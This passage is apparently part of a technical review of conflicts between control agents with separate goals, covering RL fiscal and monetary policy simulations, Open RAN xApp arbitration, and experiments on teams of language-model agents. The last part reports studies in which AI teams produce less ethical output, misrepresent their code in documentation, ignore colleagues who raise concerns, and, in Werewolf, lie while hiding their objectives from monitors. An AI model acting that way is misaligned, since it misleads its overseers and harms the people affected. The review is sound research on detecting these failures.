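The closest work covers only the case where the authorities share an objective. *European sovereign debt control through reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a single learner to choose fiscal and monetary policy for the euro area, divided into a northern and a southern group of countries. The learner is trained to keep inflation, output and public debt near their targets. It did about as well as an established method of optimal control, and sometimes better. But cooperation is built into the model, and there is no version in which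 the authorities pursue separate goals, so the results don't show how much cooperation helps.

Climate simulations have used both separate and shared rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes RICE-N, where each region learns to maximise the utility of its own consumption, and JUSTICE, where 57 regions share a reward for low temperature and high global output. The two use different models of the economy and climate, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of sharing a reward. In RICE-N, changing how regions negotiate led to materially different climate and economic outcomes even though their rewards stayed the same. Designers may therefore be able to improve outcomes by changing how agents negotiate instead of rewriting their goals.

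Several studies suggest factors that a direct test would have to control for, including the learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compares nine methods of training a single central bank. The best was tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It also beat traditional policy rules. If one central bank's results depend this much on the method, a comparison of goals has to use the same method throughout.

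Scores also vary by chance. The best method's average score was −615, with a spread of 310. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, an experimenter would need about 77 runs under each reward to detect a difference of 100 points at roughly two standard errors. Pairing the runs, so that the same random shocks occur under both rewards, would reduce this to about 16 pairs if the paired results had a correlation of 0.8. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses paired runs to compare a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, keeping the learning algorithm and training procedure fixed. The simulated government pursues growth, equality or both. The same design could be used to compare separate and shared rewards.

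The experimenter must also decide when to stop training. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, a Bank of England paper, keeps the fiscal and monetary rules fixed and lets households learn. Rawat explains that the rules cover all four combinations of active and passive authorities in Leeper's sense. An older model of learning reached equilibrium only when one authority was active and the other passive, but the households in this paper could reach it in all four cases. But they learned slowly, and learning could become unstable unless the researchers stopped it early. The apparent stability of a division of goals may therefore depend on the learner and on how long it trains.

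### How far the results depend on the modelled economy

In a simulation, a designer can restart the same economy and change only one agent's reward, which no finance ministry can do. A long run also gives estimates of effects that take decades to appear.

These estimates depend on how realistically the simulated individuals react to policy. EconGym's individuals base their decisions on their assets, education and age, and on some statistics about the rich and the poor, but not on the tax rate or interest rate. A tax increase affects their behaviour only after it has changed someone's wealth or the distribution of income, so nobody works less in anticipation of it. Lucas criticized older economic models for this weakness, which also removes one way that one authority's policy could disturb another's target. In the simulation by Dwarakanath and colleagues, households do observe taxes and interest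 rates, but there are only two households, and they choose from five levels of work and five of consumption at each firm.

Mi and colleagues show that simulated consumption, work and wealth come closer to American data as the population grows from 10 to 100,000. A good match under existing policies does not show that the model would respond correctly to a new policy. They acknowledge they have not calibrated government interventions to real responses, because suitable data are scarce. Their pension formula also follows the Chinese system, while the households imitate Americans.

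Language models might produce more natural reactions. *SimCity* (2025) uses them to play households, firms, the central bank and the government, and its simulated economy reproduces a list of well-known macroeconomic patterns. But the paper states that the simulation is not quantitatively calibrated and does not predict reality. A company that simulates its own AI agents has an advantage because it can run the actual agents in the simulation and needs to model only the customers, suppliers and staff around them.

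## Mobile networks: control programs that disturb each other's targets

A mobile operator may run agents that other companies wrote and whose goals it cannot change. The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. Open RAN, a set of standards published by an industry group called the O-RAN Alliance, lets an operator combine radio equipment and control software from different suppliers. A controller connected to the base stations runs control programs called xApps, which read measurements and send back new settings within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A slower controller runs similar programs called rApps.

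Four xApps recur in the research:

| Program | Target | Typical instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saving | Low power consumption | Transmit power, switching cells off |
| Load balancing | Even load across cells | Handover offset |
| Mobility robustness | Few dropped connections | Handover offset |
| Coverage and capacity | Strong signal, high capacity | Transmit power, antenna tilt |

A handover passes a phone's connection from one cell to the next, and the handover offset shifts the point at which this happens. Two programs share that offset, and two share the transmit power.

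*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, traces the problem back before Open RAN, to the self-organising functions of 4G networks. One supplier wrote all of those functions and could list every interaction between them, but with Open RAN there may be nobody who can.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter to different values. Load balancing may lower a crowded cell's handover offset to move phones elsewhere, while mobility robustness raises it to prevent premature handovers. The second command replaces the first, and the program that sent the first one is not notified. Its target has not improved, so it sends its command again. The setting can alternate indefinitely, but it does not escalate as the two agents' efforts did earlier, because each command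 replaces the last instead of adding to it.

In an indirect conflict, the programs set different parameters that affect the same measure. Antenna tilt and the handover offset both move the boundary where phones switch cells. If a coverage program adjusts the tilt while a load balancer adjusts the offset, fewer handovers may succeed.

In an implicit conflict, the programs have no parameter or measure in common, and the link between them becomes visible only when performance falls. For example, an energy-saving program may switch off one of a cell's carriers (frequency channels), leaving the cell with less capacity and causing congestion. A program responsible for service quality then records lower throughput but has no information about the cause.

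A direct conflict involves a single column of the effect matrix, because two agents share one instrument but have different targets. By the counting rule, no pairing can help, so the operator has to find a compromise or add an instrument. The exception is again when the agents accept overlapping ranges of values, as Zolghadr and others confirmed in simulations that Wadud and colleagues describe.

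An indirect conflict involves two known effects in the same row. There may be enough instruments for all the targets, so pairing tests such as the relative gain can help. An implicit conflict comes from an effect that the designer assumed to be zero. By the survey's definitions, it becomes indirect once someone records the link, so the two types differ only in what the operator knows.

Other researchers distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts differently. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, call a conflict indirect if both programs try to improve the same measure and implicit if they pursue different ones. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the O-RAN Alliance's definitions as incomplete and the difference between these two types as hard to understand. Counts of each type are therefore difficult to compare between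 studies.

Many remedies also require the operator to know in advance how the control programs affect each other's targets. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) points out that operators do not always know this, and uses a neural network to reconstruct the links from data.

### Remedies that change the pairing

The most thorough remedy is to change which program controls what. Wadud and colleagues describe a 2014 design in which Zia and others divided control of the handover offset so that mobility robustness would not undo load balancing during congestion. In *xApp Distillation*, Erdol, Wang and colleagues go further and merge several trained programs into one that controls all their parameters. Adding another program later requires retraining the merged one.

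Operators can also refuse to run some programs together. A system called PACIFISTA tests programs in a sandbox, estimates how badly each pair would conflict, and blocks combinations whose estimated conflict exceeds a limit the operator chooses. Blocking a combination removes an agent, which may leave no agent responsible for its target.

Such changes are difficult when the programs come from competing suppliers, since most xApps are not open source. Cinemre and colleagues add that an operator cannot modify a program that has passed its tests, and can rarely predict which programs will run together. Most of the research therefore focuses on how to handle the programs' commands without changing the programs themselves.

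Work by Tall and others on 4G functions is the nearest equivalent in the survey to the engineers' pairing tests. They used a matrix of the interactions to coordinate the control loops, and derived a condition under which the loops are stable together. Most later methods compare individual commands and do not address the stability of the whole group.

### Priority rules and scheduling

A priority rule is the simplest form of arbitration. The controller intercepts each command before it reaches the base station and checks whether another program's command already applies to the same parameter. If so, it rejects the lower-ranked program's command. To catch indirect conflicts, it also needs a list of parameters that affect the same measure. Each program formally keeps its assigned target, but whenever commands conflict, the higher-ranked program controls the parameter and the controller disregards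 the other program's target.

A scheduler instead decides which programs may act at a given time. Cinemre and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four radio units and 16 users. One program set the transmit power on each block of radio capacity, and the other decided which user received the block. Both were trained to maximise the total data transmitted, but each was trained alone, with the resource the other controlled divided equally.

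Running the two programs together reduced performance by 5% when traffic was light and users moved slowly, and by 16% when traffic was heavy and users moved fast. The power program sometimes gave little power to blocks that the other program had assigned to a user who needed them. Sharing a goal was not enough to coordinate the programs' actions, as with the two agents that both aimed for an outcome of 1.

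The scheduler learned to choose among the programs based on the users' average speed and the amount of traffic. When it could only run one or both of the two trained programs, it did better than leaving both on all the time but worse than running either one alone. This may be because a program's last settings stayed in force after the scheduler switched it off. The best results came from adding two simple programs that divided power and capacity equally, so that the scheduler could choose a trained program or a simple one for each instrument.

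Scheduling temporarily changes the pairing by changing which agent holds an instrument. In this experiment, both instruments still served the same target.

### Weighing service quality

A controller can also choose a value that neither program requested. QoS-aware conflict mitigation (QACM) predicts how each candidate value of a shared parameter would affect each program's measure. It then looks for the value that keeps as many programs as possible above their minimum service levels, giving more weight to the important ones. This arbitrates with a loss function much like Theil's, except that exceeding a program's minimum reduces the loss little or not at all.

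Other methods use bargaining theory. One maximises the product of the programs' utilities, which favours balanced results. If one setting gives two programs utilities of 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 and 4, the products are 9 and 16, so the method chooses the second setting despite its lower sum.

These methods often rely on utilities reported by the programs themselves. Wadud and colleagues warn that a program can gain by misreporting, and that none of the studies they reviewed uses a mechanism that makes truthful reporting the best strategy. The standard mechanism requires payments, which are generally unavailable in a radio network. A supplier whose program competes for influence has a reason to exaggerate, unlike a department that shares its employer's interests.

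### Trying actions in a digital twin

*COMIX* (2025) uses a digital twin, a simulation that imitates the live network, to resolve conflicts between two power-control programs. One program maximises data rates and the other maximises energy efficiency. The controller tests both proposals in the twin and applies the one that scores better. Each program keeps its objective. Cinemre and colleagues object that testing every proposal could take too long and that the result depends heavily on the twin's accuracy.

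Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, measured what happens when the twin becomes inaccurate. They simulated seven cells with 42 devices. In the central cell, an energy-saving program requested the lowest transmit power, 0.01 watts, and a coverage program requested the highest, about 40 watts. The controller could choose either value or one of 19 between them, and scored each by

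*U* = *T* − *wP*

where *T* is the total throughput in Mbit/s, *P* is the transmit power in watts, and *w* is the weight that the operator gives to energy.

The weight *w* largely determines the compromise. The best power was about 0.8 watts when *w* was 0.1 and fell to the minimum when *w* was 5. Maximum power was a poor choice even when energy counted for little, because it caused interference in neighbouring cells.

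Almohammedi and colleagues made the twin inaccurate by having it overestimate the neighbours' transmit power. With a 10-decibel (tenfold) overestimate, a controller that always relied on the twin's predictions achieved about 53 Mbit/s, while their own controller achieved about 64 Mbit/s. Their controller keeps a running average of the difference between the predicted and actual scores, and returns to the best setting it has used so far when that average reaches a limit of 1. The latest error has a 30% weight in the average, so the average takes four steps to reach the limit if the error is a constant 1.5, and never reaches it if the error stays below 1.

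The test favours this fallback. The twin was perfect for the first ten steps, so the controller had already found the best setting before the errors began, and the live network never changed. A real twin may become inaccurate because the network has changed, and the old setting may then no longer be good. Almohammedi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the optimum changes slowly. They also chose the limit of 1 because it gave the best results on the evaluation runs.

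In their comparison of the new controller with a QACM-style rule, the ranking depends on the criterion. The QACM-style rule met both of its service requirements, a throughput minimum and a power limit, in every case, while the new controller met 74% of them. But measured by *U*, the QACM-style rule lost almost three times as much as the new controller, relative to the best setting.

### Intervening only when it is worth the cost

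Every intervention takes computing time, adds messages and can disturb programs that were working well. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, therefore propose that the controller first decide whether a conflict deserves a response. It estimates the net benefit of each available remedy as

*U* = η*L* − ξ*u* − *C*

where *L* is the expected loss from doing nothing, η is the share of that loss the remedy removes, *u* is the uncertainty, ξ is a penalty for it, and *C* is the cost of intervening. The controller intervenes if the best remedy's net benefit exceeds 0.18, ignores the conflict if it is below −0.02, and otherwise waits. It also waits if uncertainty is very high. After two postponements, it intervenes anyway.

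When QACM resolves a direct conflict, the study sets η at 0.88 and ξ at 0.05. If the uncertainty is 0.4 and the cost is 0.15, an expected loss of 0.5 gives a net benefit of 0.27, so the controller intervenes. An expected loss of 0.3 gives 0.094, so it waits, and a loss of 0.1 gives −0.082, so it ignores the conflict.

Across 30 simulated runs with all four programs from the table, about 118 conflicts occurred per run. The next table compares the proposal with two simpler rules.

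| Rule | Interventions per run | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene if net benefit is positive | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |
| Proposed rule | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |

The proposed rule gains the most per intervention but the least per conflict. If the net benefit already accounts for the downsides of intervening, an operator should care about the total gain, which is highest under the simple rule of acting whenever the net benefit is positive. The higher threshold makes sense only if interventions have downsides that the formula omits or if its estimates are unreliable. Nearly half of the proposed rule's interventions happened only because the two postponements had run out, and these gained much less than the others. All the figures are the model's estimates, since nobody applied the decisions to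 a network and measured the result.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), did apply them, in a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices. The revised rule protects a minimum signal strength of −95 dBm (a logarithmic unit; values closer to zero are stronger). It predicts the next signal strength and adds a margin of 3.36 decibels on either side, wide enough to cover 95% of past prediction errors.

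If the coverage program requests one decibel more power and the energy-saving program requests one less, the requests cancel out and the predicted signal equals the current one. The controller allows both requests if the signal is at least −91.64 dBm, because even a large error would leave the signal above the minimum. It intervenes if the signal is below −98.36 dBm and waits if the signal is between the two values. When it intervenes, it reduces the power cut only as much as necessary. At −92.5 dBm, after the permitted waiting time, it would allow 14% of the cut.

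| Policy | Throughput, Mbit/s | Energy, joules | Signal below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage program always wins | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Revised rule | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The revised rule did best on every measure, though the signal was still too weak at more than half of the decisions. The priority rule used more energy than the revised rule and produced a weaker signal. The higher energy use is expected, because the priority rule blocks every conflicting power cut, while the revised rule allows some. But blocking those cuts should also strengthen the signal, and the paper offers no physical explanation for why the signal was weaker.

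Wadud and colleagues report 30% fewer interventions than under the priority rule, 280 instead of 400 in one run. But a postponement also delays the power cut until the next cycle, and if postponements count as interventions, the number falls only from 400 to 381. Both versions of the proposal arbitrate without changing the pairing.

### Tests with real radios

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested a priority rule over the air at an O-RAN Alliance-approved test laboratory in the Washington area. They used a USRP X310 software-defined radio, the open-source base station software srsRAN and three Samsung phones. The cell had two slices, each a part of the network's capacity reserved for a particular group of users. Every ten seconds, one xApp gave the priority slice a larger share if it had more phones, while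 the other divided capacity equally.

With one phone in each slice, both programs requested a 50–50 split. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first program's formula gave that slice 58%, while the second still gave it 50%. The researchers ran the test ten times without conflict control and ten times with the first program always overriding the second.

| | No conflict control | Priority rule |
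|---|---|---|
| Mean throughput, Mbit/s | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Average standard deviation within a run | 2.96 | 0.65 |

The improvement in stability is clear, since even the least steady run with the rule varied less than the steadiest run without it. The 6% rise in throughput could easily be due to chance, because the averages of individual runs with the rule ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 Mbit/s. Switching off the second program would probably have had the same effect, since the rule rejected its commands whenever the two disagreed. The experiment therefore measures the harm from the conflict, but not any benefit from keeping both programs.

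Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, used the same model of radio with newer base station software, five phones and three slices. One program moved capacity between slices according to demand, and another guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one phone in each slice. In 17 minutes, the researchers recorded 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts.

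These numbers are weak evidence of how often conflicts would occur in practice, because the set-up made most of the conflicts inevitable. The slices started with 34%, 33% and 33% of capacity, and the first program could add at most five points, so no slice could provide the guaranteed 40%. Sinha and colleagues counted each such case as a direct conflict, although the two programs set different parameters. The three guarantees also added up to 120%, which the researchers counted as an indirect conflict. The detector ignored repetitions within 20 seconds, so a 17-minute run could produce only about 51 indirect conflicts and 154 direct ones.

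The experiment included no attempt to resolve the conflicts or measure their effect on throughput. It used a replay of the recorded demand to compare the program that moved capacity with a fixed division. Moving capacity reduced unmet demand by 12% to 33%, but increased the total demand served by only about 2%. Slices exceeded their maximum in 13% of the measurements in a short period and 39% in a longer one, so the limits did not fully control how much capacity each slice used.

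### Commercial networks and the O-RAN Alliance's requirements

Both laboratories used a single cell, so neither could test conflicts over handovers between cells. The results for schedulers, digital twins and selective intervention come from simulations. Armstrong and others at Ericsson used historical data from about 800 cells in commercial networks to predict how a proposed change of settings would affect performance. Their work helps estimate the effect matrix, but does not show how well any arbitration method performs with paying customers. Wadud and colleagues cite a market count of more than 50 independent suppliers developing commercial xApps and rApps.

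According to Sultana and colleagues, the O-RAN Alliance's architecture specification calls for a function in the faster controller that detects and resolves all conflicts between xApps. How to do this is much less settled. The first document devoted to the subject is a technical report, according to the O-RAN Alliance's *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024*, although some researchers call it a specification. This document covers only conflicts between xApps over commands to base stations. Erdol and colleagues describe the Alliance's proposed methods as fixed rules that ignore some programs or reverse their actions.

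The Alliance also requires suppliers to train and validate a learning program offline before an operator uses it, but programs that work well alone can still fail together, as with Mundell's two authorities. Slides from the O-RAN Software Community, which develops open-source software for the standard, describe another safeguard: an xApp requests guidance from a conflict manager before it acts. The xApp has to make the request itself, so an operator using this method needs every supplier to cooperate.

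Work on the slower controller is at an earlier stage. The O-RAN Alliance's *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* lists a second version of a study on conflicting policies and a first technical report on conflicts between the services that rApps use. Wadud and colleagues found no specification for resolving conflicts between separate controllers, such as two that manage neighbouring areas. The fast and slow levels can also conflict, because an xApp can undo the effect of an rApp's policy before the rApp has time to revise it.

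## Teams of language-model agents with separate goals

A company can change a language-model agent's objective by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions, whereas a mobile operator usually cannot change a supplier's xApp. Different ways of dividing goals are therefore easy to test with language-model agents, but most experiments on teams of these agents divide only the work and give every member the same goal.

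Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, call a setting collaborative if the agents share one objective and mixed-motive if they work together but pursue individual goals that may conflict. The retailer is a mixed-motive case. Results from collaborative teams are still useful because they show what goes wrong even when agents share an objective.

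### One goal divided into subtasks

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consultancy tasks that called for a business proposal, and the researchers modelled each task on conduct that an American regulator had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were software-team tasks that called for a program, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Every task involved a trade-off between business results and avoiding harm.

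The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and communicated by email. One of them wrote the final proposal. A panel of seven language models scored each proposal for its business value and its ethics. The panel judged ethics against the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, a published statement of how those models should behave. The software tasks needed no judges because the researchers could run each program and measure article views, misinformation, treatment costs and missed cases of sepsis.

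The table shows how much a team's average score differed from a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two Claude models from 2025.

| | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically on all three kinds of task. The ethics gap in the consultancy was partly because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals received the highest ethics score. Excluding refusals only reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the single agents as more ethical, at 0.72 against 0.38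 for teams.

With the newer model, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared on two kinds of task and was unchanged on the third. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's agents often misformatted their emails. Teams therefore do not always behave less ethically than single agents.

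In one run of the news task, the single agent's program lowered the rank of articles that looked false, and 20% of its top 50 recommendations were misinformation. In the team, one agent wrote documentation saying the program would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked suspected misinformation first. Neither had seen the other's work. The team's program got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's, but 88% of its recommendations were misinformation. In the consultancy, agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections did not consider ethics, and they stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns.

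This design does not isolate the effect of dividing goals, because all members of a team worked towards the same goal and a team also differed from a single agent in how it split information, passed messages and reviewed work. Avoiding harm was a target that no particular agent was responsible for, like the retailer's bulk discounts. An experimenter could test how much that mattered by keeping the team, its roles and its messages the same and varying only whether every agent's instructions state the ethical constraint.

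Shen and colleagues came closer to a test of conflicting goals when they generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and told a varying share of the agents, from none to all, to ignore ethics. For every consultancy with mixed instructions, there was one whose agents all had the same instructions that scored at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. This suggests that mixing objectives worsens results beyond the compromise between them. But the experiment varied only how many agents had each objective, and did not compare giving the same objectives to different roles.

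### One agent with a different objective

A misplaced objective does more damage in some roles than in others. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) measured this by changing one agent's objective while keeping its role and abilities the same.

They used the party game Werewolf with eight players. Two are werewolves, who secretly eliminate a player each night. The other six are villagers, including a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player from the werewolves. By day, the players discuss their suspicions and may vote someone out. The villagers win by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the remaining villagers in number.

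In each game, one player had a benevolent objective (its team's victory), an individualistic one (its own survival) or a malevolent one (the other team's victory). The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of objective, role and model (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-5 mini).

When every member was benevolent, the village won about 71% of games. A single individualistic member lowered this by about 14 percentage points on average, although the drop was statistically significant in only a few combinations. That member's own chance of survival did not significantly improve. A malevolent member did significant harm in every village role and with every model.

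Which role did the most harm depended on its objective. An individualistic doctor hurt the village more than an individualistic seer or ordinary villager, because it often protected itself instead of others. Qwen's doctor protected itself 38% of the time, up from 6% when benevolent, and Gemma's did so 70% of the time, up from 15%. A malevolent seer did the most harm overall, lowering the village's win rate by up to 57 percentage points, because it could gain the others' trust with accurate reports and then lie. The smaller differences between roles are uncertain, since a win rate of 70% over 30 games is compatible with a true rate from 52% to 83%.

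Fauchard and colleagues also compared what the agents wrote in private before speaking with what they then told the others. The private reasoning fell into distinct groups by objective. For instance, an individualistic seer that had identified a werewolf decided to keep quiet to avoid becoming the next victim. The public statements of players with different objectives were much harder to tell apart, and how often a player spoke did not reliably indicate its objective. Malevolent players changed how they voted, but the votes were secret. The researchers asked the other players twice a day whether anyone was pursuing a goal that did not belong to their role, and more than 90% of the answers were no.

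A company that monitors only the messages between its agents could miss a badly chosen objective in the same way. Records of the agents' actions, such as whom the doctor protects or how much an inventory agent orders, are more informative. However, Werewolf rewards players for hiding their intentions, and agents in a company usually have less reason to do so.

### Identical agents that cannot negotiate

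Agents that want the same thing can also fail to coordinate, as did the two agents whose joint outcome kept jumping between 0 and 2 because each tried to close the whole gap. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested how well copies of one language model avoid such failures in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*

Two to six simulated robots each had to reach a different destination on a 20-by-20 grid, and the team's result was the time at which the last robot arrived. Each robot had its own copy of the model, which ranked the destinations, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. When several robots chose the same destination, each copy independently named the robot that should have it. If the copies all agreed, that robot got the destination. If not, they tried once more, and after a second disagreement a random draw decided.

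Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from destination G and 5 from H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Each would choose G. A fixed rule that gives priority to the lower-numbered robot sends robot 1 to G, and the team finishes in 8 steps, when robot 2 reaches H. If both copies name robot 2 instead, robot 2 goes to G, robot 1 goes to H, and the team finishes in 5 steps. Robot 1 is closer to both destinations, so distance alone does not determine which robot should go to which destination, just as effect size alone did not determine the pairing in the distillation column.

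The researchers ran 500 trials with each of seven fairly small models, and these produced 8,511 conflicts in total. They then repeated every trial using the same rankings and the fixed rule. For comparison, the best possible assignments would have taken 13.17 steps on average.

| Model | Agreed at once | Steps, fixed rule | Steps, model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
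| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

Letting the models choose shortened completion times by 2% to 15% and reduced the number of trials still unfinished after 100 steps from 37 to 9. Completion time fell most for Qwen2.5-VL, whose poor initial rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts as Gemma's. A good way of settling conflicts helps most when the goals are divided badly at first, but Qwen's robots still finished later than Gemma's.

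The copies may have agreed so often without reasoning about one another. The researchers switched off random variation in the models' answers, and the copies' instructions differed only in which robot was replying. Two copies of a program given nearly the same input will usually produce the same output. Agents built on different models might agree much less often. Using one model for every agent therefore makes coordination easier, but it removes the protection against shared mistakes that Blinder saw in divided control.

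The whole team received the same score, so the experiment also does not show whether agents with separate goals would give way to each other. An agent scored only on its own arrival time would have a reason to name itself.

### One model that hears every department

An organisation could avoid conflicts between agents by using a single model to make decisions based on each department's advice. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CEO-Bench, a set of 13 scenarios about invented companies. The model acts as a chief executive who moves capital between business units. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing have different priorities and private information, and they give conflicting advice. The model produces a plan from all four views in a single pass, and fixed rules then score it.

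The five models were Gemma-4-27B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-Plus, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nemotron-9B, and 60 of their 65 plans met the formal constraints. The most common failure, in 21 cases, was moving too little capital for the company's situation. In 13 cases the capital went to the wrong units, and in 10 the plan contradicted the company's earlier decisions.

In one scenario, a unit with a fast-growing market needs investment, but the company has only about eight months of cash left. Marketing wants to move 20–25% of the capital, finance warns that a large shift could alarm lenders, and technology says the unit cannot absorb more than 6 percentage points yet. Claude moved 21%, in effect siding with marketing, and scored 54. Qwen-Plus and Nemotron moved 7% and 6% and scored 68 and 61. Gemma and GPT-OSS moved 14% and 12% and scored 82 and 85. Gemma sent its 14% to the growing unit, well above technology's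 limit, so a high score depends partly on how the benchmark weighs the four claims. Any organisation that uses a central decision-maker has to supply such weights, as Theil's policy-maker did.

Dai and colleagues conclude that models which engage more deeply with conflicting advice act less decisively, but their average scores show the opposite pattern. GPT-OSS and Gemma scored highest both for integrating the advice and for matching the size of the shift to the situation, while Nemotron scored lowest on both. Because the study used five models and one run per scenario, neither pattern is well established.

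These models are small or old by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The benchmark also has no version in which the department heads are separate agents, so it doesn't test whether one model reconciles their claims better than they would by negotiating.

### The case against assigning roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues from more than 20,000 runs with eight models that capable agents do better when they choose their own roles than when a designer assigns them.

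The main comparison used teams of 16 agents on long tasks that spanned several fields, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent assigned roles and the others worked in parallel. In the other, the agents took turns in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. A separate model rated the quality of the results from 0.25 to 1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the teams that chose their own roles scored 0.875 and the coordinated teams 0.767, a difference of 14%. The difference was about 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

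Only the agents that took turns could build on finished work, so the two arrangements differ in more than the choice of roles. When Dochkina compared free and fixed roles more directly, in teams of eight, free roles raised Sonnet 4.6's score by only 3.5%, from 0.574 to 0.594, and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%, from 0.574 to 0.519. This suggests that most of the advantage comes from seeing finished work. A pilot with GPT-4.1-mini supports this. Agents that chose their roles simultaneously duplicated each other's work and scored 0.503, while agents that took turns scored 0.724.

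The agents struggled most when a task involved a conflict of interests, such as a dispute over resources between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance chief. In further runs with GPT-4.1-mini, quality was 0.948 on long tasks without such a conflict and 0.614 on tasks with one. With Sonnet 4.6 agents taking turns, quality fell from 0.875 to 0.594. The evidence for letting agents choose their own roles is therefore weakest on tasks with conflicting interests, which are the kind of problem that separate goals create.

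In Dochkina's experiments, a role is also a share of the work on a common mission, and no agent is responsible for a target of its own. Other agents can therefore take over easily. When the researcher removed even the best-connected agent from a team of 32, quality recovered within one iteration. But the roles kept changing, and teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names. A company could not measure a stable effect matrix for such agents, and it would struggle to give each one suitable permissions or trace a bad payment to the agent responsible. The results support letting agents divide up a shared task if the model is strong enough, but they do not show that assigned targets are unnecessary.

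### Testing for conflict before deployment

None of these experiments took place in a working company. Reid and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that data on real failures of agent systems were still scarce, and that organisations rarely publicise failures because they fear for their reputations. A company that plans to run several agents therefore needs to look for conflicts between them itself.

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes the company to more risk than the one before:

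1. The agents act in simplified simulations that force them to coordinate and make trade-offs.
2. They work under realistic constraints, but isolated from the real business.
3. They run a small part of the business under close human supervision.
4. They go into full use, with continued monitoring.

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the company should find out why before it goes on. Close supervision in the third stage can also hide problems that appear only when people supervise less closely.

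A simulation should use the actual agents, configured exactly as they will be in the business, because a new tool or a reworded instruction can change an agent's behaviour so much that the company is in effect testing a different agent. The simulation needs to run long enough for the agents to adapt to each other, and it needs to be repeated many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Rare failures may still not appear, so testers should also try to provoke them, for example by giving two agents contradictory goals, withholding information from one of them, or creating a shortage that makes them compete.

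Even a careful simulation will miss some of what happens in the real business. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which testers choose by judging how far they trust the simulation. With a factor of 5, for example, if a failure occurs in 2% of simulated runs, testers would plan for it in 10% of real ones.

The proposed test for the retailer simulates several months of purchasing. The tester records the agents' own measures, which are stock availability and how quickly the firm turns stock back into cash, along with the whole firm's profit. A separate language model classifies every change to an order as collaborative, adversarial or an attempt to get around a rule. If split orders and "critical" labels become more common while both agents' own measures stay steady, the agents are working against each other. The tester also compares each week's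 availability and tied-up cash with the best combinations the firm could achieve. Agents that stay well short of those combinations have settled into a wasteful pattern.

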